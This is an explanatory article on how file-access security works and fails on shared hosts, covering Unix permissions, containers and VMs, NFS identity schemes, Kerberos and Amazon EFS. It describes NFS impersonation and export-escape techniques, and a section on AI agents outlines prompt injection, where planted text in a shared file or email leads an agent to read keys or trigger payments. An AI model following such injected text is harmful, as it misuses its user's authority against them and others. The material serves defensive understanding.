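# Running untrusted code on hosts with shared storage: how the security boundaries work and where they fail

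## Files, identities and guest code on a shared host

Computers often run programs that their owners do not fully trust, and those programs can often reach files that other people use. On a university cluster, many researchers' jobs use the same set of disks. A programmer may run an AI coding assistant on her laptop, in a folder she shares with colleagues. The *host* is the machine, or its operating system, that controls the storage and runs the code. *Guest code* is any program the host's owner does not fully trust, whether it runs as an ordinary process, in a container or in a virtual machine. *Shared storage* means files that guest code can reach and that other users, jobs or host programs also read or write.

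Most security boundaries on hosts with shared storage rest on one old check. The operating system compares a number attached to the running program with a number stored alongside the file, then allows or refuses the request. Designs differ in who supplies the program's number and which machine compares the two.

Suppose Alice has an account on a Linux machine, where her user ID is 1001. Her home directory holds a private key, a file that lets anyone with a copy log in to other machines as her. She can also write to a project folder that she shares with Bob, whose user ID is 1002. To plot some data, she downloads and runs a program that someone else wrote.

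### How the kernel decides

A program accesses files through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every process, or running program, has a user ID (UID), a group ID and a list of supplementary group IDs, all integers. A new process inherits copies of its parent's IDs, according to *credentials(7)* in the Linux man-pages, part of the standard Linux manual. The plotting program therefore runs as UID 1001, because Alice's command shell started it. The kernel keeps no record of who wrote the program. The one exception to inheritance is a program file with the set-user-ID bit set, which runs with the identity of the file's owner instead of the caller's.

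Each file has an inode, a record that holds the owner's UID, a group ID, nine permission bits and other fields listed in *inode(7)* in the Linux man-pages. Three bits apply to the owner, three to members of the file's group and three to everyone else. Each set has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for executing. On a directory, the execute bit means *search*, the right to look up names inside it. The kernel checks only the first set that matches the caller, so an owner without the read bit cannot read her own file even when everyone else can.

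Alice's key file grants read and write permission only to its owner, so Bob can't access it. The project folder belongs to a group that includes both of them, and the group can write to it. Anyone with write and search permission on a folder can delete or rename the files in it, so Alice's program can delete Bob's files. Setting the folder's sticky bit would prevent this by letting only the file's owner, the folder's owner and privileged processes delete or rename a file.

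Programs refer to files by name, and the kernel looks up the name one component at a time. According to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the caller needs search permission on every directory along the way. Some of those directories are mount points. To *mount* a file system is to attach it at a path, which then leads to the top of the attached file system instead of whatever was there before. The project folder may therefore be on a server in another building. Linux can also give a process a private set of mounts, so the same path can lead to different files for different processes.

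A *symbolic link* complicates the walk because it is a file whose content is another path, possibly in a different file system. Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)* calls it "a pointer to another name, and not to an underlying object". When Linux follows a link, it ignores the link's own permission bits and decides whether to allow access based on the identity of the process. Suppose Bob puts a link to Alice's key in the project folder. If Bob opens it, the kernel checks UID 1002 against the key's permissions and refuses. If a backup program with full privileges follows the link and stores the result where Bob can read it, Bob has the key. Ubuntu's *File handling* describes such links as a long-standing class of security problem, typically involving a root user following another user's link. Modern Ubuntu releases restrict link following in folders such as the system's temporary directory.

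A program that checks a path for links before opening the file can still follow one, because another program can change a component of the path between the two steps, as the Linux news site LWN reported. A newer system call, openat2, lets a program have the kernel refuse links or mount point crossings while resolving the path, so there is no gap between checking the path and using it.

### Root and its parts

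The user with UID 0 is *root*. On a traditional Unix system a process with that number bypasses every permission check the kernel makes. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into units called *capabilities*, which an administrator can grant or withhold one by one. Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists dozens, and three of them bear directly on shared files:

- CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets a process ignore the read, write and execute bits.
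- CAP_SETUID lets a process take on any user ID.
- CAP_SYS_ADMIN lets a process mount file systems and do so much else that the manual half-seriously accepts the nickname "the new root".

CAP_SETUID deserves the most attention because a program that has it can switch to UID 1002 and pass the checks on Bob's files as Bob. The program can also pass as Bob on some network file servers, because they accept a *client-stated identity*, a user ID that the requesting machine reports without proof.

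Root also has power only on the system where its UID applies. A container can have its own UID 0 that corresponds to an unprivileged user on the host, so a description of an incident that says "the code became root" is incomplete unless it specifies on which system.

### Whose kernel handles the request

For shared files, the important difference between processes, containers and virtual machines is whose kernel handles the request when guest code opens a file.

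The host's kernel enforces the security boundary for both ordinary processes and containers. A Linux container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. Namespaces limit which files, processes and network interfaces the group can name, and control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. According to MIT's course notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025), the weakness is that the kernel has no internal isolation, and researchers find new bugs every year that let a local program gain privileges through it.

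A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel, the guest kernel. When a program inside it opens a file on the virtual disk, the guest kernel looks up the path and checks the permissions. The host may receive only reads and writes of numbered blocks, in which case its kernel cannot tell which blocks are Alice's and which are Bob's. Firecracker, a small virtual-machine program discussed in the MIT notes, gives its guests a block device of this kind, partly because a file system has far more complicated state and operations. If the host instead shares a folder with the virtual machine, a program on the host, the shared-folder server, must carry out the guest's file requests under some host identity.

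gVisor, an open-source sandbox, sits between the two designs. Its central component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program on the host that reimplements the Linux system-call interface in the programming language Go. Guest code talks to the Sentry as if to a kernel, and a companion process called the Gofer handles requests that the Sentry's own restrictions rule out.

The MIT notes count the system calls, the requests a program can make of a kernel, that each design leaves open towards the host:

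| Where the guest code runs | What handles its file request first | Host system calls left open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Host kernel | About 350, the full set |
| Docker container | Host kernel, with restricted names | More than 300 |
| gVisor sandbox | The Sentry | 53 to 68, for the Sentry |
| Firecracker virtual machine | Guest kernel | 36, for Firecracker itself |

The counts are a rough gauge, because both common and rare system calls have bugs. But they are consistent with the notes' other estimate, that researchers find ways to escape virtual machines less than once a year.

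The Linux feature *seccomp* shortens the list by running a small filter program before each system call. The filter can read the call's number and arguments, but it cannot follow pointers into the program's memory, and a file name is passed to the kernel as a pointer. A seccomp filter can therefore stop a program from opening any files, but it cannot allow the project notes and refuse Alice's key. This restriction is deliberate, because the program could change the name in memory after the filter had approved it. A filter can instead hand the call to a supervising program, which can read the name but has to deal with the same race. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

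### Four questions

A stronger wall around the kernel does not settle what happens to files on the near side of it. gVisor's documentation concedes that an attacker who takes over a program in the sandbox "will still have access to whatever the sandbox is configured to have access to". To judge a design for shared storage, one has to ask about identity and permission as well as isolation:

1. Who states the identity on a file request?
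2. Who checks it, and where?
3. What changes if guest code becomes root?
4. What harm can code do while staying within its permissions?

The baseline is Alice's plotting program running as an ordinary process. The host's kernel assigns UID 1001 to her session and copies it to each new process. The same kernel checks access to local files, so it doesn't have to rely on another machine to identify the user. If the program becomes root, it can access every local file, including Bob's.

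But the program does not need root to do damage. As UID 1001, it can read the private key and, if it has a network connection, send the key to another machine. It can also change the data in the project folder or leave a script there for Bob to run under his own identity. The kernel correctly allows each of these actions because its rules allow Alice to do them herself.

### The confused deputy

Misuse of legitimate authority doesn't require a hostile program. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Its staff wanted the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, in a file there called STAT, so they gave it permission to write files in SYSX. Customers could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output.

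SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system let it open BILL, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler cannot simply refuse to write to any file in SYSX, because a user with proper access might want output there. A built-in list of sensitive files would need revision whenever anyone added a sensitive file. Hardy argued that the code that wrote the output had been correct until the compiler received its licence. The problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more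 than two sources of authority.

Hardy proposed using *capabilities*, tokens that each identify a particular file and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a token for STAT, and the customer would hand over a token for the debugging file. A customer with no authority over BILL could not supply a token for it. This sense of "capability" is older than the Linux one, which refers to portions of root's privileges that are not tied to any file. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on this principle, so he had a commercial interest in the remedy, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on that product. *Confused deputy* is still the term for a program that someone else induces to misuse its legitimate authority.

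### When an agent chooses the commands

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files. *Prompt injection* is text, in a prompt or in something else the agent reads, that steers the agent into actions its user did not intend.

Hardy's compiler at least received the file name and the customer's program through separate channels. An agent takes in its user's request, the contents of files and the output of tools as a single sequence, as the survey *From Thinker to Society* (2026) points out, and may treat a sentence in a data file as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an assessment from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending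 the command and the text separately. The NCSC sees no equivalent for language models and, as the news site The Record reported, expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk that no product removes entirely.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a failure can spread through several agents. A user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The first agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only restriction. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays, with no way to detect that the instruction came from an email.

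Researchers define Hardy's term "confused deputy" differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it only when the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user who gave the command is not, such as when an employee asks an office assistant for everyone's salaries. Under that definition, an agent running as UID 1001 on Alice's orders cannot be a confused deputy, because it has exactly her permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a wider definition, in which injected content makes the agent use its authority for an attacker's purposes: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This definition suits shared storage better, because the threat often comes from whoever wrote the file, who may have far fewer permissions than Alice.

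Harm done within a user's permissions is therefore a greater concern when an agent chooses the commands. The plotting program Alice picked was fixed before she ran it, so she could have had someone inspect it first or waited for other users to report problems. An agent composes its commands as it works, partly from what it finds in the project folder, and Bob can write to that folder. The permission bits still stop Bob's processes from opening Alice's key, but a paragraph in Bob's notes could lead Alice's agent to open it. The kernel would allow this because the agent runs as UID 1001.

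## NFS with user IDs stated by the client

Alice's plotting program ran on the machine that held her files, so one kernel both assigned its user ID and checked it. The Network File System (NFS), which Sun Microsystems developed around 1984, divides this work between two machines. An NFS server holds the disks and makes directories, called *exports*, available to other machines. A machine that mounts an export is a *client*. Suppose the university moves Alice's home directory and the project folder to an NFS server, and Alice's and Bob's workstations both mount them. The guest code now runs on a client, while the shared storage is on the server.

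### One request under AUTH_SYS

NFS clients usually identify users by a scheme called AUTH_SYS. When the plotting program asks to read Alice's private key, four things happen:

1. The workstation's kernel looks up the path and finds that it leads into a directory mounted from the server.
2. The kernel composes a remote procedure call (RPC), a message that asks another machine to carry out an operation. It adds the program's UID, its group ID and up to 16 supplementary group IDs.
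3. The server's kernel compares these numbers with the key's owner, group and permission bits.
4. UID 1001 owns the file and has read permission, so the server sends the contents.

The server checks the user and group IDs in a request as it would check those of a local process, but the client supplies them. *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* (Myklebust and Lever, 2022, RFC 9289) points out that no authority signs or verifies them. The request also includes a name for the client machine, which need not be the real one and which servers typically ignore. A request can list at most 16 supplementary groups, so if Alice belongs to 17, her kernel has to leave one out, and the server may refuse her a file that she could open locally.

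AUTH_SYS also assumes that every machine gives the same numbers to the same people. This assumption can fail without an attacker. *NFS Security* (Tekeser-Glasz and Eder, 2024), a study from the security company HvS-Consulting, notes that freshly installed systems each give their first user the UID 1000. If Bob has the second account on his new laptop, he may well be UID 1001 there, and a server that accepts the laptop as a client will treat him as Alice. Red Hat, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, warns that a "malicious or misconfigured client" can easily give a user access to the wrong files.

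### Which machines may ask

The server cannot verify a stated UID, but it can restrict which machines may state one. The administrator lists the permitted clients next to each export. According to the Linux manual page *exports(5)*, an entry can be a single host name or address, a range of addresses, a pattern of host names, or an asterisk, which admits every host. A pattern meant for one department's domain also matches every machine in its subdomains.

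On the corporate networks that Tekeser-Glasz and Eder tested, the list of allowed client addresses was often the only effective barrier. It failed when it covered too wide a range or still contained addresses that no machine used any more. Anyone who could take over such an address could reach the data.

By default, a Linux server also accepts AUTH_SYS requests only from network ports below 1024. On a Unix-like client, only root or a process with a particular capability can send from these *privileged ports*. The rule dates from large shared computers, where it kept ordinary users from sending their own NFS requests under other people's UIDs. It still restricts guest code that runs as an ordinary process, because that code has to go through the client's kernel, which fills in the real UID. It doesn't stop anyone who has root on their own machine, and Tekeser-Glasz and Eder call it a relic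 that they expect is trivial to bypass. If an administrator turns the rule off, any program that can send network traffic from a permitted client can claim any UID.

### Root squash and all-squash

*Root squash* makes the server treat requests from UID 0 (root), but no other UID, as coming from an anonymous user, by default UID 65534. Linux servers do this unless the administrator turns it off, which *exports(5)* describes as mainly useful for diskless clients. *All-squash* replaces every stated UID in the same way.

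Suppose Bob has root on his workstation and wants to read Alice's key. If he requests it as root, the server changes his UID from 0 to 65534 and refuses the request because the permission bits don't give that UID access. But root can start a process under any UID, so Bob starts one under Alice's UID, 1001, and requests the key again. His kernel correctly reports the process's UID as 1001, and the server sends the key. Bob doesn't need to exploit a bug or forge a message to do this. Red Hat likewise warns that anyone logged in as root on a client can switch users to reach files on the share.

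The outcome of a request to read Alice's key depends on the setting:

| Server setting | Client states UID 0 | Client states UID 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| Root squash off | Allowed, as root | Allowed, as Alice |
| Root squash on (default) | Refused, as UID 65534 | Allowed, as Alice |
| All-squash | Refused, as UID 65534 | Refused, as UID 65534 |

All-squash protects the key, but it locks Alice out too. Every new file also belongs to the same anonymous user, so permissions no longer separate one person's work from another's. All-squash therefore suits public downloads better than home directories.

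Turning root squash off endangers other clients as well as the server. Root on one client could then store a program that is owned by root and has the set-user-ID bit set. If another client honours the bit, any of its users could run the program as root, because the client accepts the ownership recorded on the server. Clients can avoid this by mounting the export with an option that ignores the bit.

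Even when root squash is on, it can fail to protect files that people think of as root's. According to *exports(5)*, it leaves other sensitive user and group IDs unchanged. Tekeser-Glasz and Eder found that this can expose /etc/shadow, which holds hashes (scrambled forms) of the users' passwords. On Debian Linux, the file belongs to root and to a group called *shadow*, whose members can read it. Root squash replaces group ID 0 but not the ID of *shadow*, and under AUTH_SYS the client also states its groups. A client that claims membership in *shadow* can therefore read the hashes and try to recover the passwords by guessing, though it cannot change the file. SUSE Linux has the same weakness. Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Fedora do not, because their /etc/shadow belongs to root's group.

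### File handles and the edge of an export

NFS requests identify files by *file handle* rather than by full path, so mounting only the project folder may not prevent a client from requesting the password file, which is outside that folder. A file handle is a string of bytes that the server issues to identify a file and that the client returns without interpreting. In NFS version 3, a client first requests the handle of the export's top directory from a separate mount service, which checks the export list before replying. The client then uses that handle to obtain handles for the files and folders below.

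In *NFS File Handle Security*, Traeger, Rai and colleagues examined the handles that Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris servers issued when Linux 2.4 was current. A typical handle contained a file system ID, a device number, an inode number and a few other fields, with very little randomness. They estimated that an attacker could guess a Linux handle in about four days on a fast network. The attacker could then bypass the mount service and avoid being logged, since servers generally logged only mounts. Newer servers of the time checked the client's address on every request, but a machine on the list of permitted clients would still pass. Traeger and colleagues modified a Linux server to issue random handles instead and found the slowdown acceptable.

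NFS version 4 removed the separate mount service but still uses handles. When a Linux server receives a handle, it can easily tell which file system the file is in. It is harder to tell whether the file is inside the exported folder, because the inode number does not identify the folder. An optional *subtree check* solves this by adding location information to the handle. However, a client can then lose access to a file it has open when someone renames the file, so the Linux tools have left the check off by default since version 1.1.0.

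The manual says that disabling the check has "mild security implications". The experiments by Tekeser-Glasz and Eder suggest that this is too mild. A client could read and write files elsewhere on the same file system, within the permissions of the UID and groups it stated, as long as five conditions held:

- The server ran Linux.
- The subtree check was off.
- The export was a folder within a file system, rather than the whole of it.
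- The top directory of the file system had a predictable inode number, as it does in many common file systems.
- The client was able to mount the export.

They confirmed this for ext4, XFS and btrfs. On btrfs, the exposure included snapshots that the server had not mounted. Windows servers resisted because they sign handles by default, which lets a server reject handles it did not issue.

Tekeser-Glasz and Eder prefer to give every export its own file system, so that a client has nothing outside the folder to reach. Red Hat had already told administrators in *Securing NFS Mount Options* to export only entire file systems, because a client might otherwise "break out".

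### Which default setups were exposed

All five conditions can hold on an ordinary installation. Tekeser-Glasz and Eder describe a fully patched Debian machine with default settings, on which the administrator enables NFS and exports the folder /srv. Unless /srv is on its own file system, permitted clients can also reach the machine's logs, its web pages and, through the shadow group, its password hashes. After they reported this, their discussion with Debian's security team ended in a call for more documentation. They and SUSE concluded that there was no simple technical fix.

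Two products created such exports themselves. FOG, a program for copying disk images to many computers, set up one export for uploading images and a read-only export for distributing them. Both were on the same file system without a subtree check, so a client could write to the read-only export and to the folder of startup files that other computers load. All-squash kept clients away from the server's operating system, so it has some value even where it cannot separate users. The flaw affected the default installation, according to its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2024-39916*. The FOG developers fixed it by turning on the subtree check. Tekeser-Glasz and Eder give the fixed version as 1.6, while Tenable's *CVE-2024-39916* gives it as 1.5.10.30.

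The other product was openmediavault, a storage system based on Debian. Its users' folders had the subtree check and were safe. But it also exported a read-only parent folder on the same partition as the operating system, and a client could read the password hashes through this folder. The developers added the check there too, in version 7.4.6-1.

The manual still described the change of default as upcoming. Because of a typo, it also listed the wrong option as protection against these attacks, namely the one that disables the check. The maintainers corrected both errors after Tekeser-Glasz and Eder reported them in June 2024.

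Tekeser-Glasz and Eder did not try to measure how common such setups are. They found affected projects mostly by searching GitHub, and their remarks on typical company networks are based on their own assessments. Server logs would not provide the answer either, because the Linux audit system does not record what NFS clients do with files. The NFS server runs inside the kernel and bypasses the audit system, and the two know of no monitoring product that records this activity.

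### What encryption adds

Plain AUTH_SYS traffic is unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read or alter the files and the stated UIDs. RFC 9289 defines how to send NFS calls over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. The client first sends an empty call to ask whether the server supports TLS. If it does, they set up an encrypted session and use it for the calls that follow.

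The server proves its identity with a certificate. The client can present one too, or stay anonymous, as a web browser usually does. Myklebust and Lever write that an anonymous client "leaves a critical security exposure", because it can still send a false user ID undetected. They recommend certificates on both sides whenever AUTH_SYS is in use. The server can then use the client's proven identity to decide whether to accept its UIDs.

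A certificate is much better evidence of a machine's identity than an address, which another machine can take over. But the standard gives the server no way to tell whether one person or many people use a certificate, so the server cannot use it to authenticate users. If Bob's workstation has a valid certificate, Bob can still become root, switch to UID 1001 and ask for Alice's key over the TLS connection.

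Administrators also have to make TLS mandatory. The first, empty call is unencrypted, so an attacker on the network path can alter the exchange to make it appear that the other side does not support TLS. A client that prefers encryption but does not require it will then continue unencrypted. According to *exports(5)*, a server accepts clients with or without TLS unless the administrator sets a stricter rule for the export. Tekeser-Glasz and Eder still considered the technique too experimental for production use at the end of 2024.

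AUTH_SYS offers little proof of identity, but Myklebust and Lever say it remains in use mainly because the only well-defined alternative is burdensome to deploy. Administrators must supply every client with cryptographic keys, including machines that exist only briefly. A cloud provider may also want to authenticate the machines while leaving its customers to manage their own users, which the alternative makes difficult.

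### The attempt to change the standard

The NFS version 4 specifications describe AUTH_SYS as "OPTIONAL", which most readers would take to mean it is harmless. David Noveck of the storage company NetApp calls this a mistake in *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols* (2026), his draft replacement for the specifications' security chapters, which contain no threat analysis. He submits the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

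According to the March 2026 version, the new text would probably say that clients "SHOULD NOT" use AUTH_SYS without encryption or proof of the client's identity. Servers could still support such use but "SHOULD" do so only with other measures that make it safe. In IETF documents, these words allow exceptions for good reasons, and Noveck accepts both the difficulty of changing existing software and the need to work with older machines as such reasons. He concedes that "MUST NOT" might make sense, but the working group is very reluctant to declare software non-compliant when it followed the earlier rules. An existing server could therefore keep accepting bare UIDs and still comply.

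The draft is a long way from being a standard. *Security Needs for the NFSv4 Protocols* (2021), by Noveck and RFC 9289 co-author Charles Lever, had already criticised the protocol's "inadequate approach to security". Five years later, the latest version of Noveck's text is number 15, dated 24 June 2026, which repeats that the word "OPTIONAL" obscured significant security problems. The draft will expire on 26 December unless he renews it, and it presents many of its changes as proposals on which the working group has yet to agree. Its file name still begins with his name, whereas the companion document on access control lists now has the prefix that the IETF uses for drafts a working group has adopted.

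### When one team controls every client

One defense of AUTH_SYS is that Bob should never have had root. On this view, if one team administers every client, the kernels will send the right UIDs and the server can safely accept them. The older RPC standard, which Myklebust and Lever quote, relies on much the same assumption. Under that standard, AUTH_SYS is legitimate only if the applications and the network "can be secured externally" and both ends use privileged ports.

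A well-run computer lab can meet these conditions. The administrators install every workstation, keep root to themselves, give each person the same UID on every machine and allow no other machines on the network. Alice's plotting program runs as an ordinary process, so it has to use the mounted directory, and her kernel sends the server the program's UID, 1001. The program can read her key and damage the project data, but it cannot open Bob's private files. The defence succeeds here because Alice is no worse off than when the files were on her own disk.

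The defence fails if guest code becomes root on a workstation. Root on an NFS client can read more than the local files, because it can state the UID of anyone who has files on the export, including people who have never used that workstation. A kernel bug on one client can therefore expose a whole department's home directories, apart from files that only root may read. Administrators have to keep the kernel patched on every client.

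Guest code may not need to attack the workstation's kernel if it can send its own requests to the server. Suppose Alice runs the plotting program in a virtual machine on her workstation. The program can be root inside the virtual machine, use privileged ports there and compose a request that states Bob's UID, 1002. If the virtual machine has its own network address and that address is not on the export list, the server will refuse the request. But if the workstation forwards the traffic under its own address, the request may appear to come from the workstation. It will then fail only if forwarding changes the source port to one above 1023 or another control blocks it. The server may therefore accept any user ID the program states, even though the virtual machine's isolation can remain intact and root inside it has no power over the workstation.

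An *egress filter*, which controls the outside network services that guest code can contact, can close this route by blocking the virtual machine's traffic to the file server. The filter is simple to write for NFS version 4, which needs only one port. Requiring client certificates also works if guest code cannot read the workstation's private key. But root on the workstation may be able to read that key and can change any filter that runs there. To withstand a compromised client, the server needs proof of identity from each user, which NFS can obtain through Kerberos, a system of cryptographic tickets.

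## NFS with Kerberos, and cloud file systems that assign the identity

Under AUTH_SYS, a file server accepts whatever user ID a permitted client sends. Kerberos removes this weakness by making each user prove their identity, so a client cannot act for someone who has never logged in to it. Some cloud file systems remove it by ignoring the ID the client sends and applying one that an administrator chose in advance.

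### From login to file request

Kerberos relies on a central server, the key distribution centre (KDC), which shares a secret key with every user and every service. Alice's workstation can compute her key from her password. The NFS server has nobody to type a password, so it stores its key in a file called a *keytab*. Five things happen between Alice's login and her plotting program's first look at a file:

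1. Alice logs in. Her workstation uses her password to prove her identity to the KDC, which issues a *ticket-granting ticket*. She won't need the password again until this ticket expires, often ten hours or a day later.
2. The plotting program opens a file on the NFS server. The workstation presents the ticket-granting ticket to the KDC and receives a *service ticket* for that server. It contains Alice's name and a temporary key, and the KDC encrypts it with the NFS server's own key so that nobody else can forge one.
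3. The workstation sends the service ticket to the NFS server and shows that it has the temporary key. The two machines then set up a *security context*, a set of shared keys and settings for Alice's requests.
4. The workstation sends the file request with an identifier for the context, a sequence number and a checksum that only a holder of the context's keys can compute.
5. The server verifies the checksum, looks up the UID that belongs to Alice's Kerberos name, and compares 1001 with the file's owner and permission bits.

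*RPCSEC_GSS Protocol Specification* (Eisler, Chiu and Ling, 1997) defines how remote procedure calls use such contexts. The server tracks recent sequence numbers and discards repeats, so an eavesdropper can't replay one of Alice's requests. When her ticket expires, the server rejects further requests until the client sets up a new context. The server normally also looks up Alice's groups, which removes AUTH_SYS's limit of 16 groups.

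NFS offers three levels of protection under Kerberos, and they differ in how much of each message they cover:

| Setting | What it adds | What someone on the network path can still do |
|---|---|---|
| krb5 | A checksum on the request header | Read or alter file names and contents |
| krb5i | A checksum on the rest of the message | Read file names and contents |
| krb5p | Encryption of the rest of the message | See which procedure the client called |

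krb5, krb5i and krb5p all prove who sent the header, but with krb5 alone, an attacker could keep Alice's valid header and replace the instructions that follow it. krb5p leaves the procedure number readable, which reveals little in NFS version 4 because almost every request calls the same procedure. An administrator can also combine krb5 with TLS, which encrypts the whole connection.

Kerberos helps only if the file requests themselves use it. *Real Authentication in NFS* (2006), a blog post, explains that logging in through a directory service that uses Kerberos is not enough, contrary to a common belief. The login proves Alice's identity to the directory, but her workstation may still send bare user IDs to the file server. Enabling AUTH_SYS alongside Kerberos on an export leaves a similar gap. Oracle's *Considerations for Security* advises against this because users could then mount the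 export without Kerberos.

The Andrew File System (AFS) had already taken this approach. Carnegie Mellon University began developing it around 1983 for a campus where users worked at their own machines and only the file servers had to be trustworthy. AFS uses Kerberos to authenticate users and attaches an access list to each directory. The list separates rights that Unix permission bits combine, so a group can be allowed to add files to a directory but not delete any. Volunteers still maintain an open-source version, OpenAFS, which had a new release in May 2026.

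### Root on a client, with and without Alice's ticket

Suppose Bob has root on a workstation that Alice has never used. As under AUTH_SYS, he can start a process under Alice's UID, 1001. But the workstation has no ticket for Alice and cannot obtain one without her password or key, so the server refuses the request. The previous section's program, which runs as root in a virtual machine and sends Bob's UID, 1002, fails for the same reason.

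Bob gains nothing by making the request as root either. By default, a Linux client uses the machine's own Kerberos credential for requests from UID 0, according to a manual page at Root.cz. *Real Authentication in NFS* notes that root squash still applies to such requests unless the administrator has exempted root.

Root on a workstation where Alice is logged in can do much more. The Linux client keeps each user's ticket in a file, typically in /tmp, with the user's UID in its name, as Debian's *gssd.man* explains. When a process needs a file from the server, the kernel calls a helper program to set up a security context with the ticket for that process's UID. Root can therefore start a process under Alice's UID, 1001, and the client will use her ticket. Root can also copy the ticket file to another machine. If the file includes her ticket-granting ticket, the copy also works for other services,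 such as a mail server that accepts Kerberos.

Expiry limits the damage because, according to *gssd(8)* (Song, Adamson and colleagues, 2007), a context on the client lasts by default only as long as the service ticket used to create it, and an administrator can set a shorter time. Alice may not be able to end the context sooner by deleting her ticket, because the kernel can keep using a context it has already set up. Root can also record her password when she next logs in, and the password does not expire with the ticket.

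With Kerberos, a compromised client immediately exposes only the users with live tickets on that machine, rather than everyone with files on the export. This is a large improvement for a personal workstation, but a smaller one for a shared login server where hundreds of people have tickets at once.

The plotting program can misuse Alice's ticket without becoming root. It runs as UID 1001, so the server accepts its requests as hers, and it can read her ticket file. AUTH_SYS has no ticket file to steal. If the program has a network connection, it can send the ticket elsewhere, and someone can use it after Alice has stopped the program. Some systems keep tickets in kernel memory or in a separate service, but Alice's processes must still be able to use them.

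### Jobs that run after the user has left

Suppose Alice submits an analysis on Friday evening that will run all weekend. Her Kerberos ticket expires on Saturday, and the NFS server stops accepting the job's requests. To finish, the job needs a way to act for Alice while she is away, and an intruder could use the same mechanism to impersonate her.

The simplest solution is to store Alice's long-term key in a keytab, which the job can use to log in as her at any time. Anyone who copies the keytab can also log in as her to every service that accepts her Kerberos identity, until she changes her password. Ticket expiry no longer limits how long a thief has access. A site can reduce the damage by giving the job its own Kerberos identity, with access only to the folders it needs.

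Ticket renewal avoids storing the key. A helper program exchanges the ticket for a fresh one before it expires, without a password, up to a limit that the KDC sets, often a week. An intruder who steals the ticket can renew it too, so the exposure lasts days instead of hours. A job that waits in a queue past the limit still fails.

The Linux service *gssproxy* stores the keytab and carries out Kerberos operations for other programs, so Alice's job can reach her files without being able to copy her key to another machine. But gssproxy identifies callers by the UID that the local kernel reports. Anyone who can run a process as Alice's UID, 1001, can have gssproxy use her key, and root can read the keytab directly.

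With *constrained delegation*, Alice's key does not have to be on the machine. A service, such as the one that starts batch jobs, logs in with its own key and requests a ticket to the NFS server from the KDC in Alice's name. The KDC issues such tickets only for destinations on a list that an administrator controls. In the basic form, the service must also show a ticket that Alice presented to it. An extension called *protocol transition* removes this condition, so the service can act for her even when she has not logged in with Kerberos.

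Protocol transition suits a weekend job, but it lets whoever holds the service's key request tickets in the name of any user the administrator has not exempted. The list of allowed destinations keeps an intruder away from the mail server. However, root on the job-starting machine can still impersonate Alice, Bob or almost anyone else to the NFS server, much as under AUTH_SYS. An administrator who uses protocol transition therefore has to protect that machine nearly as well as the KDC.

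### Access points on Amazon EFS

Cloud programs usually run unattended, so they often have no user login to base access on. Amazon Elastic File System (EFS), a network file service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can assign the program an identity instead.

EFS does not do this by default. It accepts the user and group IDs that a client sends, including UID 0, and leaves root squash off, according to AWS's *Network File System (NFS) level users, groups, and permissions*. AWS's *Using IAM to control access to file systems* adds that the default policy admits any anonymous client that can reach the file system over the network. With these defaults, EFS offers less protection than a Linux NFS server with its default root squash and a short list of allowed clients.

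An administrator can change this with an *access point*, a named entry point to the file system with its own settings. AWS's *Enforcing a user identity using an access point* describes how the administrator gives the access point a UID, a group ID and, optionally, further groups. EFS then ignores the IDs in each request, uses the access point's IDs to check permissions, and records them as the owner of any new file. This is all-squash with an identity chosen for each access point. Enforcement is optional, and AWS supplies an automated check, *efs-access-point-enforce-user-identity*, to find access points that lack it.

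Suppose Alice's virtual machine mounts her home directory through an EFS access point that assigns UID 1001. If guest code becomes root and sends a request with Bob's UID, 1002, EFS ignores that UID and treats the request as coming from UID 1001. Root therefore gains no extra access to the files, and there is no Kerberos ticket to steal.

The access point can also fix a root directory, which the client sees as the top of the file system. AWS's *Enforcing a root directory with an access point* compares this to a Linux server without the subtree check. EFS makes its file handles unpredictable and does not disclose handles for files outside the directory. But a client that obtains such a handle in another way, for example through a second access point, can use it to read and write the file. Permission bits still apply, so the risk is greatest when several access points share a UID.

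### Who may use an access point

An access point determines what a client can do after it connects, while the AWS permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), determines who can connect. A virtual machine or program presents an IAM *role*, an identity for software, and the file service checks whether that role may mount the file system, write to it or act as root. A policy can require a role to use a particular access point.

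Without such a policy, guest code may be able to bypass the restriction. If Alice's virtual machine can also mount the file system directly, its root user can claim any UID through that mount. If the machine's role may use Bob's access point, root can mount the file system through it and receive UID 1002.

This mistake is easy to make because IAM allows access if either the role's policy or the file system's policy grants it, so a narrow rule in one does not cancel a broad rule in the other. AWS's *Control client access to an S3 Files file system*, written for a newer service that also has access points, recommends explicitly denying the role every access point except the intended one. An explicit denial in the file system's policy still applies if someone later grants the role more permissions. For workloads that should have no access, AWS also recommends blocking the network connection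 so that the client cannot attempt to mount the file system.

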